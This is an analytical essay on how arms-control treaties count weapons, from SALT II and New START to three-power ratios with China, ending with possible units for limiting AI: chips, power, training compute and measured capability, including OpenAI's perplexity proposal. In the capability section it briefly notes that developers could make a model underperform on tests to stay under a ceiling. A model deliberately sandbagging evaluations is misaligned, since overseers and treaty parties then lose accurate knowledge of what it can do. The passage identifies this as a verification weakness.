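The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles, and the United States had none. Both countries promised not to convert light launchers into heavy ones or build new fixed launchers, so identical obligations preserved the Soviet monopoly on these missiles. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also put the Soviet lead in missile throw-weight, or payload, at about two to one, though the two forces were about equal with bombers included.

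The difference in throw-weight came partly from American choices. The United States had built small, accurate, solid-fuel missiles, while the Soviet Union had built large, liquid-fuel ones. Ford said that the agreement left the United States free to catch up, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt pointed out that existing Minuteman silos could hold a new missile with three times the throw-weight. This answered the complaint that the agreement was unfair, but it meant that the United States would have to build bigger missiles to correct an inequality under an arms control agreement.

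Firmage and Henry estimated in their 1975 law journal article *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the Soviet Union could put 6,700 or more warheads on its land-based missiles under the Vladivostok terms. The SALT II ceiling of 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs lowered this only a little. With 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, the Soviet Union could have had 6,152 warheads on these missiles. The United States had 1,650. Even if it had filled its remaining 270 places with a new ten-warhead missile, it would have reached only 4,350.

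At Vladivostok, Ford offered to drop an American demand to limit heavy missiles with MIRVs if Brezhnev agreed not to limit what bombers could carry. Brezhnev asked how anyone could count a plane with ten missiles as one weapon, and Ford replied that heavy missiles raised the same problem. Both objections were valid. Each country wanted to count the other's most heavily loaded weapons by what they carried and its own as single units.

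### The Backfire bomber

The Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a new Soviet bomber that the ceilings did not count. The dispute was over whether it could reach the United States. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study by Croker, an American air force colonel, gives it a combat radius of at least 2,500 nautical miles without refueling. SALT II put the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union at 5,500 kilometers, or about 2,970 nautical miles. On these figures, the plane could not reach even the nearest part of the United States and return without refueling, but it could attack on a one-way flight or if it refueled in the air.

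American officials disagreed with one another, as well as with the Soviet Union, about whether to count the Backfire bomber. Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department in the talks, tried to have it counted in 1973, but Kissinger told the delegation to drop the subject. Just after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire would not count. Senator Jackson wanted to count about 50 of the planes, and Kissinger then let the delegation raise the matter after all. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave different estimates of the Backfire's range. The Americans also avoided pressing the point about refueling, because their own bombers depended on it and they wanted to keep their tankers out of the talks.

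The two governments settled the matter outside the treaty. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the plane intercontinental range, including by refueling, and he confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more by the end of 1985, when the treaty was to expire, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it had to count. The United States did not have to count its FB-111s, smaller bombers of which it had about 75. Croker thought the Backfire was not one of the major issues in SALT II, but it became one of the most popular issues with the treaty's opponents, probably because an uncounted bomber is much easier to explain than throw-weight.

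### The case against SALT II and the replies

Nitze became the treaty's best-known critic. "It limits the wrong things," he wrote, in a passage collected in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), and he thought the limits were too high to matter. He worried about the danger to American silos, which is easy to work out from the declared figures. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers. An attacker would need 2,108 warheads to send two to each, and 211 SS-18s could carry them. The Soviet Union would still have about 600 other launchers under the 820 ceiling. The United States could not do the same, because it would need 2,796 warheads to send two to each of the 1,398 Soviet launchers, and its land-based missiles carried about 2,150 in total.

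Nitze had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that such an attack could leave an American president with no good reply. The surviving submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. If the president used them against cities, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities with the missiles it had held back. Nitze thought both governments would understand this in a crisis and the weaker one would give way.

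General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, told senators that the United States would be unable to maintain essential equivalence for the first time under the treaty. Eugene Rostow, a former State Department official, argued that limiting the number of weapons would shift Soviet effort into improving their quality, which was no cheaper to match.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, replied that the country would be worse off without the treaty. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that planned American strategic forces would cost about $50 billion from 1980 to 1985 under the limits, and that matching a larger Soviet buildup without them would add $10 billion to $30 billion. The treaty's caps on warheads per missile support his argument, because without them the Soviet Union could have added 308 warheads to the total facing American silos by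 fitting one more to each SS-18.

Paul Warnke, Carter's chief negotiator in 1977 and 1978, rejected the idea that small leads mattered. In *Apes on a Treadmill*, a 1975 article in *Foreign Policy*, he compared the superpowers to animals that run hard and get nowhere, and he urged the United States to try restraint and see whether the Soviet Union would follow. Nitze and Jackson opposed his appointment. The Senate confirmed him as negotiator by 58 votes to 40, and the 40 votes against him were more than enough to block a treaty.

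Robert Jervis supplied the theory behind this position in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He argued that when each country can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, the relative size of their forces is a poor guide to who will back down. A state with more warheads can hit more targets, but it cannot protect its own cities. The outcome depends on how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will accept.

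The figures support Jervis's view of the likely result of an attack. In 1979 the United States had 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each, so if half the submarines were at sea, roughly 2,500 warheads would survive the loss of every silo. No Soviet leader could have counted on an American president not using them. But Nitze was right to object to the unit being counted. If vulnerable silos were the danger, a ceiling on launchers did little about it, and it encouraged both countries to put as many warheads as they could on each permitted launcher. Firmage and Henry, who favored arms control, had drawn the same conclusion in 1975 and proposed that both countries gradually give up all land-based missiles.

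### START I and the move to warheads

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, in July 1991. It put a ceiling on warheads. Gorbachev had accepted inspectors on Soviet soil, so the two countries no longer had to rely only on what they could see from above. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, kept warheads as the main unit but counted them differently.

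| Limit for each side | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 700 deployed; 800 including launchers and bombers not deployed |
| Counted warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Warheads on heavy missiles | 1,540 | no separate limit |
| Missile throw-weight | 3,600 metric tons | no limit |
| Warheads counted for each missile | fixed number for the type | number actually loaded |
| Warheads counted for each bomber with cruise missiles | 10 if American, 8 if Soviet | 1 |

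START I dealt directly with the complaints about SALT II by limiting heavy missiles and throw-weight. It allowed each country 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles. At ten warheads each, that meant 154 missiles, half the number the Soviet Union had. The throw-weight limit required the Soviet Union to cut its total by nearly half. The limits were the same for both countries, but the United States was already below them, so only the Soviet Union had to make cuts.

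Missiles still counted by type. A Minuteman III counted as three warheads, an SS-18 as ten and an American Trident II as eight, normally regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Bombers counted as far fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers, so the United States could have 3,000 cruise missiles that counted as 1,500 warheads. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

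### The New START bomber rule

New START replaced the fixed warhead numbers for missiles with actual counts. Each country declared how many warheads were on its deployed missiles, and inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check. But the treaty used a fixed number for bombers, counting each deployed bomber as one warhead.

Applying all four sets of rules to the same force shows the effect of these choices most clearly. Suppose a country has 300 missiles of a type that START I counts as carrying eight warheads, but has loaded only four on each. It also has 60 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles.

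| Rule | Missiles count as | Bombers count as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok aide-mémoire, Soviet reading | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 delivery vehicles |
| SALT II | 300 | 60 | 360 delivery vehicles |
| START I | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 warheads |
| New START | 1,200 | 60 | 1,260 warheads |
| Weapons it could actually deliver | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

START I puts the force a quarter above its real capacity, and New START puts it at little more than half.

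Two countries with the same warhead count under New START can therefore differ widely in how many weapons they can deliver. If State A has 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 of these bombers, its count is 1,550. State B, with 1,550 warheads on missiles and no bombers, has the same count, but A can deliver 2,690 weapons, 74 percent more than B. Each time A removes one warhead from a missile and adds one bomber, its count stays the same but it can deliver 19 more weapons.

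The gap between the United States and Russia was smaller because both had bombers, but an American B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles and a Russian Tu-160 can carry 12. Sixty of either would count as 60 warheads, although the B-52s could carry 1,200 and the Tu-160s 720.

The rule still had good arguments behind it. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an accurate count of loaded weapons would have been zero, while a count of what each plane could carry would have included weapons in storage. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. Undercounting them encourages countries to rely more on bombers and less on fast missiles. Schelling had wanted agreements to favor weapons by their character in this way, though New START did it by making the count less accurate.

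New START also did not count warheads in storage. In September 2022, in one of the last full exchanges of data, the United States declared 1,420 warheads on 659 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,549 on 540. Russia had more counted warheads, but the United States had more missiles with room for extra warheads, so it could have added hundreds from storage without building a new missile.

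## Why relative limits are harder with three or more powers

When two countries negotiate, each compares itself with one rival. When a third joins, each must also consider what would happen if the other two combined their forces. The countries' demands can then be impossible to meet together at any level of weapons, even if every government bargains in good faith.

### The arithmetic of three powers

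Suppose three states have forces of size a, b and c, and each insists on a force at least as large as the other two combined. The first two states therefore demand a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c.

Adding them gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, so c cannot be greater than zero.

The third state's demand played no part in this, so two such states are enough to make agreement impossible unless the third disarms completely. Without an agreement, if all three build to meet their own demands, the race has no natural end. From 100 weapons each, they would go to 200, then 400, then 800.

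Even if each of three powers plans to fight its rivals one after the other, no two of them can both be strong enough to win. By Lanchester's square law, a fleet that must beat two rivals of 100 ships in turn needs about 141 ships rather than 200. In general, a fleet of a ships needs a² ≥ b² + c² to beat fleets of b and c ships in turn. For the second state to meet the same standard, b² ≥ a² + c² must also hold. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c², which is impossible if the third state has any ships.

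Some weaker demands can be met:

| Demand | Example | What each state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Each matches any single rival | 100, 100, 100 | Any two can outnumber the third by two to one |
| One state matches the other two combined | 100, 50, 50 | Two states accept half the leader's strength |
| Two states are equal and the third is smaller | 100, 100, 60 | The third accepts a lower rank, and the leaders accept that a rival could combine with it |

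Under the 5:5:3 ratio of 1922, Britain and Japan together had 8 to America's 5, which helps explain why the United States wanted their alliance to end.

States may also settle for a fixed fraction of their rivals' combined strength. If each of three states wants at least a fraction f, adding their demands shows that f can't exceed one half, and all three can have one half only if they are equally strong. Under the naval rule that an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, a defender is safe with two-thirds of the attacker's strength. Two states can both have that much, but three can't if any two might attack the third together. All three could be safe only if the attackers needed at least twice the defender's strength. With five states, if any four might attack the fifth, the attackers would have to need at least four times the defender's strength.

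Three nuclear powers could avoid this problem if each wanted only to retaliate, because each would need only enough weapons for some to survive an attack, however many the others had. Relative numbers become a problem again when governments want to destroy each other's missiles or care about rank.

### France and Italy

France accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships in 1922, the same limit as Italy, but it had first asked for ten new battleships totaling 350,000 tons, more than Japan's share. Charles Evans Hughes appealed directly to the French premier, Aristide Briand, who accepted the lower figure for battleships but refused a similar limit on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

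French officers resented equality with Italy because France had to defend an Atlantic coast and a large overseas empire as well as the Mediterranean. If France kept a third of its battleships in the Atlantic, it would have about 117,000 tons to face Italy's 175,000. By the square law, the Italian fleet would win a battle between them with three-quarters of its ships left. Italy replied that it depended on seaborne imports that passed through straits other countries controlled. Benito Mussolini's government also valued equality with France for its own sake.

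At the London conference of 1930, Italy offered to accept any limit, however low, as long as no other power in continental Europe had a higher one. Japan demanded a similar common ceiling in 1934. France said it needed about 724,000 tons of warships by 1936 and would accept less only if other powers promised to help it against an attack. The United States refused to make such a promise, and Britain would not add to its existing commitments.

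France wanted enough ships to face Italy and Germany together, while Italy wanted as many as France. If f, i and g are the French, Italian and German fleets, the demands are f ≥ i + g and i ≥ f, which can both be met only if g is zero. Germany had a small but growing fleet in 1930, so no compromise on French and Italian tonnage could satisfy both countries, although a guarantee against Germany might have changed what France wanted.

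After France and Italy stayed out of the 1930 tonnage limits, British ministers brokered a separate deal between them in March 1931. It collapsed within weeks over whether France could start replacement ships due for completion after 1936. Meanwhile, Germany had begun the Deutschland, a small armored ship with 11-inch guns. France answered in 1932 with the battleship Dunkerque, and in 1934 Italy began two battleships officially rated at 35,000 tons.

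### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

The Versailles treaty of 1919 had limited Germany to six small battleships and barred it from having submarines. Adolf Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935. On June 18, Britain agreed in an exchange of notes that Germany could have a fleet 35 percent as large as the British Commonwealth's. The ratio was to be permanent, whatever other countries built, and would normally apply to each type of ship. Germany could have 45 percent of British submarine tonnage, and could go up to 100 percent if it decided that circumstances required it and discussed the increase with Britain first. Any extra submarines had to fit within the overall 35 percent.

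Applying the ratio to Britain's limits under the 1922 and 1930 treaties gives these figures:

| | Britain (tons) | Germany at 35% | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 183,750 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 541,700 | 189,595 | no limit |
| Total | 1,201,700 | 420,595 | |

Limiting Germany to 35 percent of British naval strength appealed to Britain mainly because it had to plan for war in Europe and the Pacific at once. With Japan at 60 percent, the two together would have 95 percent of Britain's strength. But Japan had already given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so only the German limit was likely to last. The ratio also meant that if Britain built 100,000 tons of ships to face Japan, Germany gained the right to build another 35,000.

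The agreement looked much worse to France. Two months earlier, Britain had joined France and Italy in condemning Germany's breach of the Versailles treaty. Now it had approved a German battleship fleet larger than France's 1922 quota. That quota had equaled about 74 percent of the German and Italian totals combined under the Versailles limits, but it fell to 49 percent under the new terms. The French government objected that Britain could not on its own release Germany from a treaty that many countries had signed. In October 1935, France began building the battleship Richelieu, exceeding the tonnage it was allowed to start before 1937. When Britain complained, France cited the Anglo-German agreement.

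Germany could not have built much faster in the first few years even without a limit, because its shipyards lacked the capacity. It broke the rules on ship size instead. The battleship Bismarck, begun in 1936, displaced over 41,000 tons, though Germany declared 35,000. In December 1938 Germany claimed its right to equality in submarines, and in January 1939 Hitler approved a building plan that would have far exceeded the ratio. He renounced the agreement on April 28, a month after Britain promised to defend Poland. Britain had damaged French trust by signing an agreement that did little to slow German shipbuilding.

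### Why New START had no successor

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so keeping its limits after February 5, 2026 would have required a new treaty or an informal understanding.

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the U.S. under secretary of state for arms control, said Washington did not want the old limits because a treaty with only one nuclear rival was no longer appropriate (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). The treaty had covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile, which included thousands of shorter-range weapons. It also left out new Russian systems, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and every Chinese weapon. Two days before DiNanno's statement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that for true arms control "it's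 impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). But Liang reports that in January President Donald Trump said he would make a deal with Russia alone.

Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) blames the suspension on American hostility and missile defenses. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for at least another year if the United States did the same. The ministry complained that Washington never formally replied, and it concluded that neither country was bound any longer. Russia nevertheless promised to keep to the limits as long as the Americans did.

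Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding as New START expired. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that such a deal would keep the treaty's numbers without its definitions or inspections. Russia could choose whether to call its Oreshnik missile intercontinental or intermediate-range, and the United States could put more warheads on its submarines without Russia knowing. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the two governments had no dialogue by August and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

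Russia also wants to count British and French weapons. Putin raised them when he suspended the treaty in 2023, much as Soviet negotiators had in the 1970s. Britain and France have roughly 500 warheads between them, and China has more than 600. If Russia insisted on matching the United States, Britain and France together, and the United States insisted on matching Russia and China together, their demands would be:

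Russia ≥ United States + 500 and United States ≥ Russia + 600

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 1,100, so no American and Russian totals could satisfy both. Washington has not formally demanded to match the other two powers combined, but it has cited their combined threat as a reason for rejecting the old limits.

How much China's buildup should change the number of American weapons depends on what the weapons are for. Retaliation requires enough survivable weapons to deter both Russia and China, while destroying their missiles first requires more weapons with each new silo. In November 2026, *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) listed 310 deployed Russian intercontinental missiles and 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, including empty ones. Aiming two warheads at each would take 1,720 warheads, more than the 1,550 that New START allowed. Russia alone would take 620. Many of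 these missiles are mobile and hard to hit, so the calculation understates the difficulty of such an attack.

### China's refusal and the Shenzhen summit

China says the two largest nuclear powers must cut first. On February 5, a foreign ministry spokesman said China's forces were on a "totally different scale," according to The Sun Daily's *China will not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage* (2026). The next day, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said it would not join negotiations "at this stage," though he urged the United States to accept Putin's offer. In May, the Foreign Ministry repeated that further cuts by the largest powers would create the conditions for others to join.

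China also gains by waiting. Its stockpile is now about 16 percent the size of America's. American officials expect it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would raise that figure to 27 percent. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) gives a projection of 1,500 by 2035, or 40 percent. These percentages assume that the American stockpile stays the same. The Soviet Union similarly improved its position by building missiles during the first SALT talks.

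Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, in the first meeting of its kind. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration contained no limits, timetable or steps toward either. But Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, since the ministry had stated that condition six months before.

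The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States or among all three, as reported in Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). But he said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. In December, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, wrote in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations were under way in any format.

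### A freeze, a ratio or an equal ceiling for China

Lewis puts the American stockpile at 3,748 warheads in September 2023, the last official count. For the other two countries, Lewis cites the U.S. Strategic Command, which gives about 4,600 warheads for Russia and more than 600 for China. The table applies each form of limit to these figures, rounding China's to 600.

| Limit on warheads | United States | Russia | China |
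|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | stays at 3,748 | stays at 4,600 | stays at 600 |
| Ratio of 5:5:3, with the top share at 3,000 | cuts 20% | cuts 35% | may triple to 1,800 |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | no change | cuts 19% | may build six times its present force |
| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | cuts 84% | cuts 87% | no change |

Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze their nuclear forces at the present size, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Including Britain and France would partly answer Russia's complaint. But China would have to stop its buildup midway and stay far behind, while the United States and Russia would give up only increases they have not yet made.

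A freeze would also require the parties to agree on what already exists. Lewis estimates that China has about 492 deployed missiles and bombers, but would have about 642 if it loaded all its launchers. Those totals are 75 and 97 percent of the American figure of 659. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count the empty launchers, as they did with half-built battleships in 1921, but satellites cannot easily show which launchers are empty.

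A ratio could give China room to grow without promising it equality, but China would have to sign a document ranking it below the other two, as Japan did in 1922 and later regretted. Separate promises could produce a ratio without stating one. Before the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese answered, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" If the United States did, it would have 1,748, about three times as many as China has now. If China stopped at 1,000, it would have 57 percent as many as the United States, close to the share Japan accepted. Only Trump has described this exchange, and he called such a cut "a hard thing." The cut would also depend on Russia, which would have more than two and a half times as many warheads as the United States if it made no cuts.

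An equal ceiling avoids the insult of a lower rank, but its level determines which countries give up the most. The South China Morning Post's *China ‘happy’ to join nuclear talks if US cuts arsenal* reported that Fu Cong, a Chinese diplomat, said China would be "happy" to join talks if the United States came down to its level. Japan had made much the same offer when it proposed a common upper limit, and the United States has been no more willing to accept it from China. A ceiling at the American level would permit the Chinese buildup that the United States wants to stop.

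Lewis gets around this by changing the unit of account. Each president would pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two did. The gap between the three countries is much smaller in missiles and bombers than in warheads:

| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Could add under a ceiling of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | 41 |
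| Russia | 540 | 160 |
| China | about 492 | about 208 |

The American and Russian figures date from September 2022. No country would have to cut anything. Satellites could do most of the checking, so China would not have to admit inspectors. Each government would only have to declare which of its weapons counted.

This is probably the easiest option for all three to accept, because it offers China equal rank while leaving everyone room to build. It is also a loose limit, as the Vladivostok ceiling was. China could keep adding warheads to its missiles, and Lewis concedes that the pledge would not stop China from moving toward parity. He wants the pledge mainly to buy time for talks before new building programs become hard to stop. The ceiling would not cover the short-range Russian weapons that DiNanno complained about or the British and French forces that Putin wants to count. It would also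 collapse more easily than a two-country pledge, because if any one of the three exceeded 700, the other two would be free to do the same.

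## What an AI agreement could count

Every naval and nuclear limit needed a unit that all parties would accept, and an agreement on AI would need one too. Compute is the usual candidate, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, while anyone who has a copy of an AI model can make another. The parties could count compute in several ways, or try to measure what the finished systems can do.

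| Unit | What the parties would count | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI chips owned, in H100-equivalents | Chip makers, customs officers and inspectors; satellites for large sites |
| Electrical power | Megawatts that data centers draw | Utilities; satellites, from the cooling equipment |
| Operations per training run | Arithmetic used to train one model | The developer, and inspectors with access to its records and chips |
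| Total operations per year | Arithmetic used to train and run all models | Data center operators, and inspectors with meters |
| Measured capability | Test scores | Anyone with full access to the model |

### Chips

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Analysts usually convert another chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its speed by the H100's, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. A country's total is a fair guide to how much AI it can train and run, as tonnage was to the strength of a battle fleet.

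The conversion has the same weakness as the naval yardstick of 1929, because chips differ in more than one way. Suppose State A owns 50,000 chips that calculate twice as fast as an H100 but read their memory no faster, and State B owns 100,000 H100s. Each state has 100,000 H100-equivalents. They are about equal in training, which depends mostly on arithmetic. But generating text often depends on how fast a chip reads its memory, so B could have twice A's capacity for that work.

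A state could stay under a chip limit by using hardware that the agreement leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider only specialized AI chips in *How to Catch a GPU*, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. But they warn that new training methods need less communication between chips, which makes it easier to spread training over many small sites or consumer hardware.

A state could also rent chips abroad. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If B rents 20,000 chips in A's data centers, the parties have to agree whose limit those chips count against.

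### Electrical power

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, day and night. Utilities already meter this power, and the site has to release it as heat, so power is among the easiest quantities for an outsider to observe.

Electrical power is a poor measure of strength because newer chips do more computation per watt. If one side's chips were three times as efficient as the other's, an equal ceiling in megawatts would give that side three times as much compute. Each side could also raise its compute without using more power by replacing old chips with new ones.

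A large electrical load does not show what the power is used for, either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock. Power probably works better as a check on another unit. If a government declares 5,000 H100-equivalents at a site that draws 30 megawatts, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

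### Operations per training run

An agreement could limit how many additions and multiplications go into training any one model. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make training illegal above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Recent models may take less compute to train than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer. The models below 10²⁶ included some that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would not have stopped any of these models.

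Like the 1936 naval treaty, a limit on each training run would restrict size but not numbers. A country with ten times as many chips as another could train ten times as many models at the maximum size. The limit might still prevent the most dangerous models, but it would do little to control the balance between the parties.

It also requires a definition of a run, because developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. A developer could stay under the ceiling by declaring each stage a separate run, or by starting from a model that somebody else had trained and published. To guard against this, one of the proposals sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training.

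### Total operations per year

An annual total would cover all the computing a country's chips do, including running trained models. Running models matters because a country that can run more copies can use more of them for weapons research or cyberattacks.

A common rule of thumb shows how the two uses compare. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) and each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model has N parameters and its developer trains it on D tokens, generating T tokens costs as much as training did when

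2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The same amount of arithmetic would let it generate 30 trillion tokens, enough for about 19,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second for a year. Real systems would run fewer copies, because chips do arithmetic less efficiently when generating text. Still, a chip cluster built to train one model can then run a very large number of copies of it.

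An agreement that limited training but not the use of trained models would be difficult to enforce because the two are hard to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model based on the scores. Most of the computation may go into generating the answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

A limit on operations also does not count idle chips. If A runs 200,000 chips half the time and B runs 100,000 identical chips all the time, their annual totals are equal, but A could quickly double its output by running its chips all the time. Warheads in storage posed a similar problem under New START. A limit on chips avoids this problem because it counts chips whether or not they are running.

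### Why the same compute yields more each year

All these measures of compute become less reliable guides to capability over time, because developers keep finding better ways to use compute by improving model design, the choice of training text and training methods. Epoch AI, a research group, calls these gains software efficiency and estimates how much of the improvement in leading models came from them rather than from more training compute.

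Suppose efficiency multiplies by g each year. After t years, a given amount of compute does the work that gᵗ times as much would have done at the start. A country with 1/R of its rival's compute can therefore match what the rival does today after

t = ln R ÷ ln g

years. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gap is worth ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

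| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to make up a twofold gap | Years to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 times | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If both countries triple their efficiency every year, the one with a tenth of the other's compute stays 2.1 years behind. If it quadruples its efficiency every year while the leader triples, it catches up in eight years with no change in the number of chips. A fixed ratio of chips therefore preserves the ratio of capability only if ideas spread evenly between the parties.

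If a limit is meant to prevent a particular capability, it doesn't matter who is ahead. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year and efficiency triples annually, training it will take about 10²⁵ in 2.1 years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling to get the same protection. The tonnage of a 35,000-ton battleship, by contrast, did not change between 1936 and 1938.

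Distillation makes the count even less reliable. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The second model benefits from the compute used to train the first, but only the second model's own training counts toward its developer's total. Dodge and Hochberg write that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, and that its R1 model of January 2025 reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. If they are right, some of R1's ability came from compute that a treaty would have counted toward American companies' totals. An agreement could add the first model's compute to the second model's count, but inspectors would have to know where the second model's training text came from.

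### Measured capability

A limit on capability would avoid the problem of efficiency by restricting what models can do, however little compute they need, but it is hard to find a test that stays useful. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much higher than 93 percent. A treaty limit based on MMLU would soon have been unable to distinguish between leading models.

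Developers could also cheat on the test in either direction. They usually want high scores, but under a ceiling they would want low ones. They could train a model to do badly or submit a weakened version of it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a capability measure that does not run out in this way. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models on November 22 and suggested that AI companies use the measure to set common limits. Eight days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made the political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued both for continuing to build AI and for limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people," in each case to keep people in control.

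The essay sets out two principles. The limits should loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. These limits compare AI with people, unlike a ratio, which compares rivals. They would work as an equal ceiling for the companies that accepted them. The leader would reach the ceiling first and have to wait, and the others could catch up.

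The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers show the model a text it has not seen before and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

and perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a ceiling on capability is a floor on loss.

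OpenAI tests its models on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

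The measure has two advantages. It has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also registers gains in pretraining efficiency, which a limit on compute misses. If a company finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with a third of the operations, the compute falls but the loss stays the same.

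OpenAI's scores also show how quickly a company could pass a series of limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the limits were 0.05 apart, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to get from one to the next at the old rate. At the new rate it would take about four months, leaving little time to build and test new safeguards.

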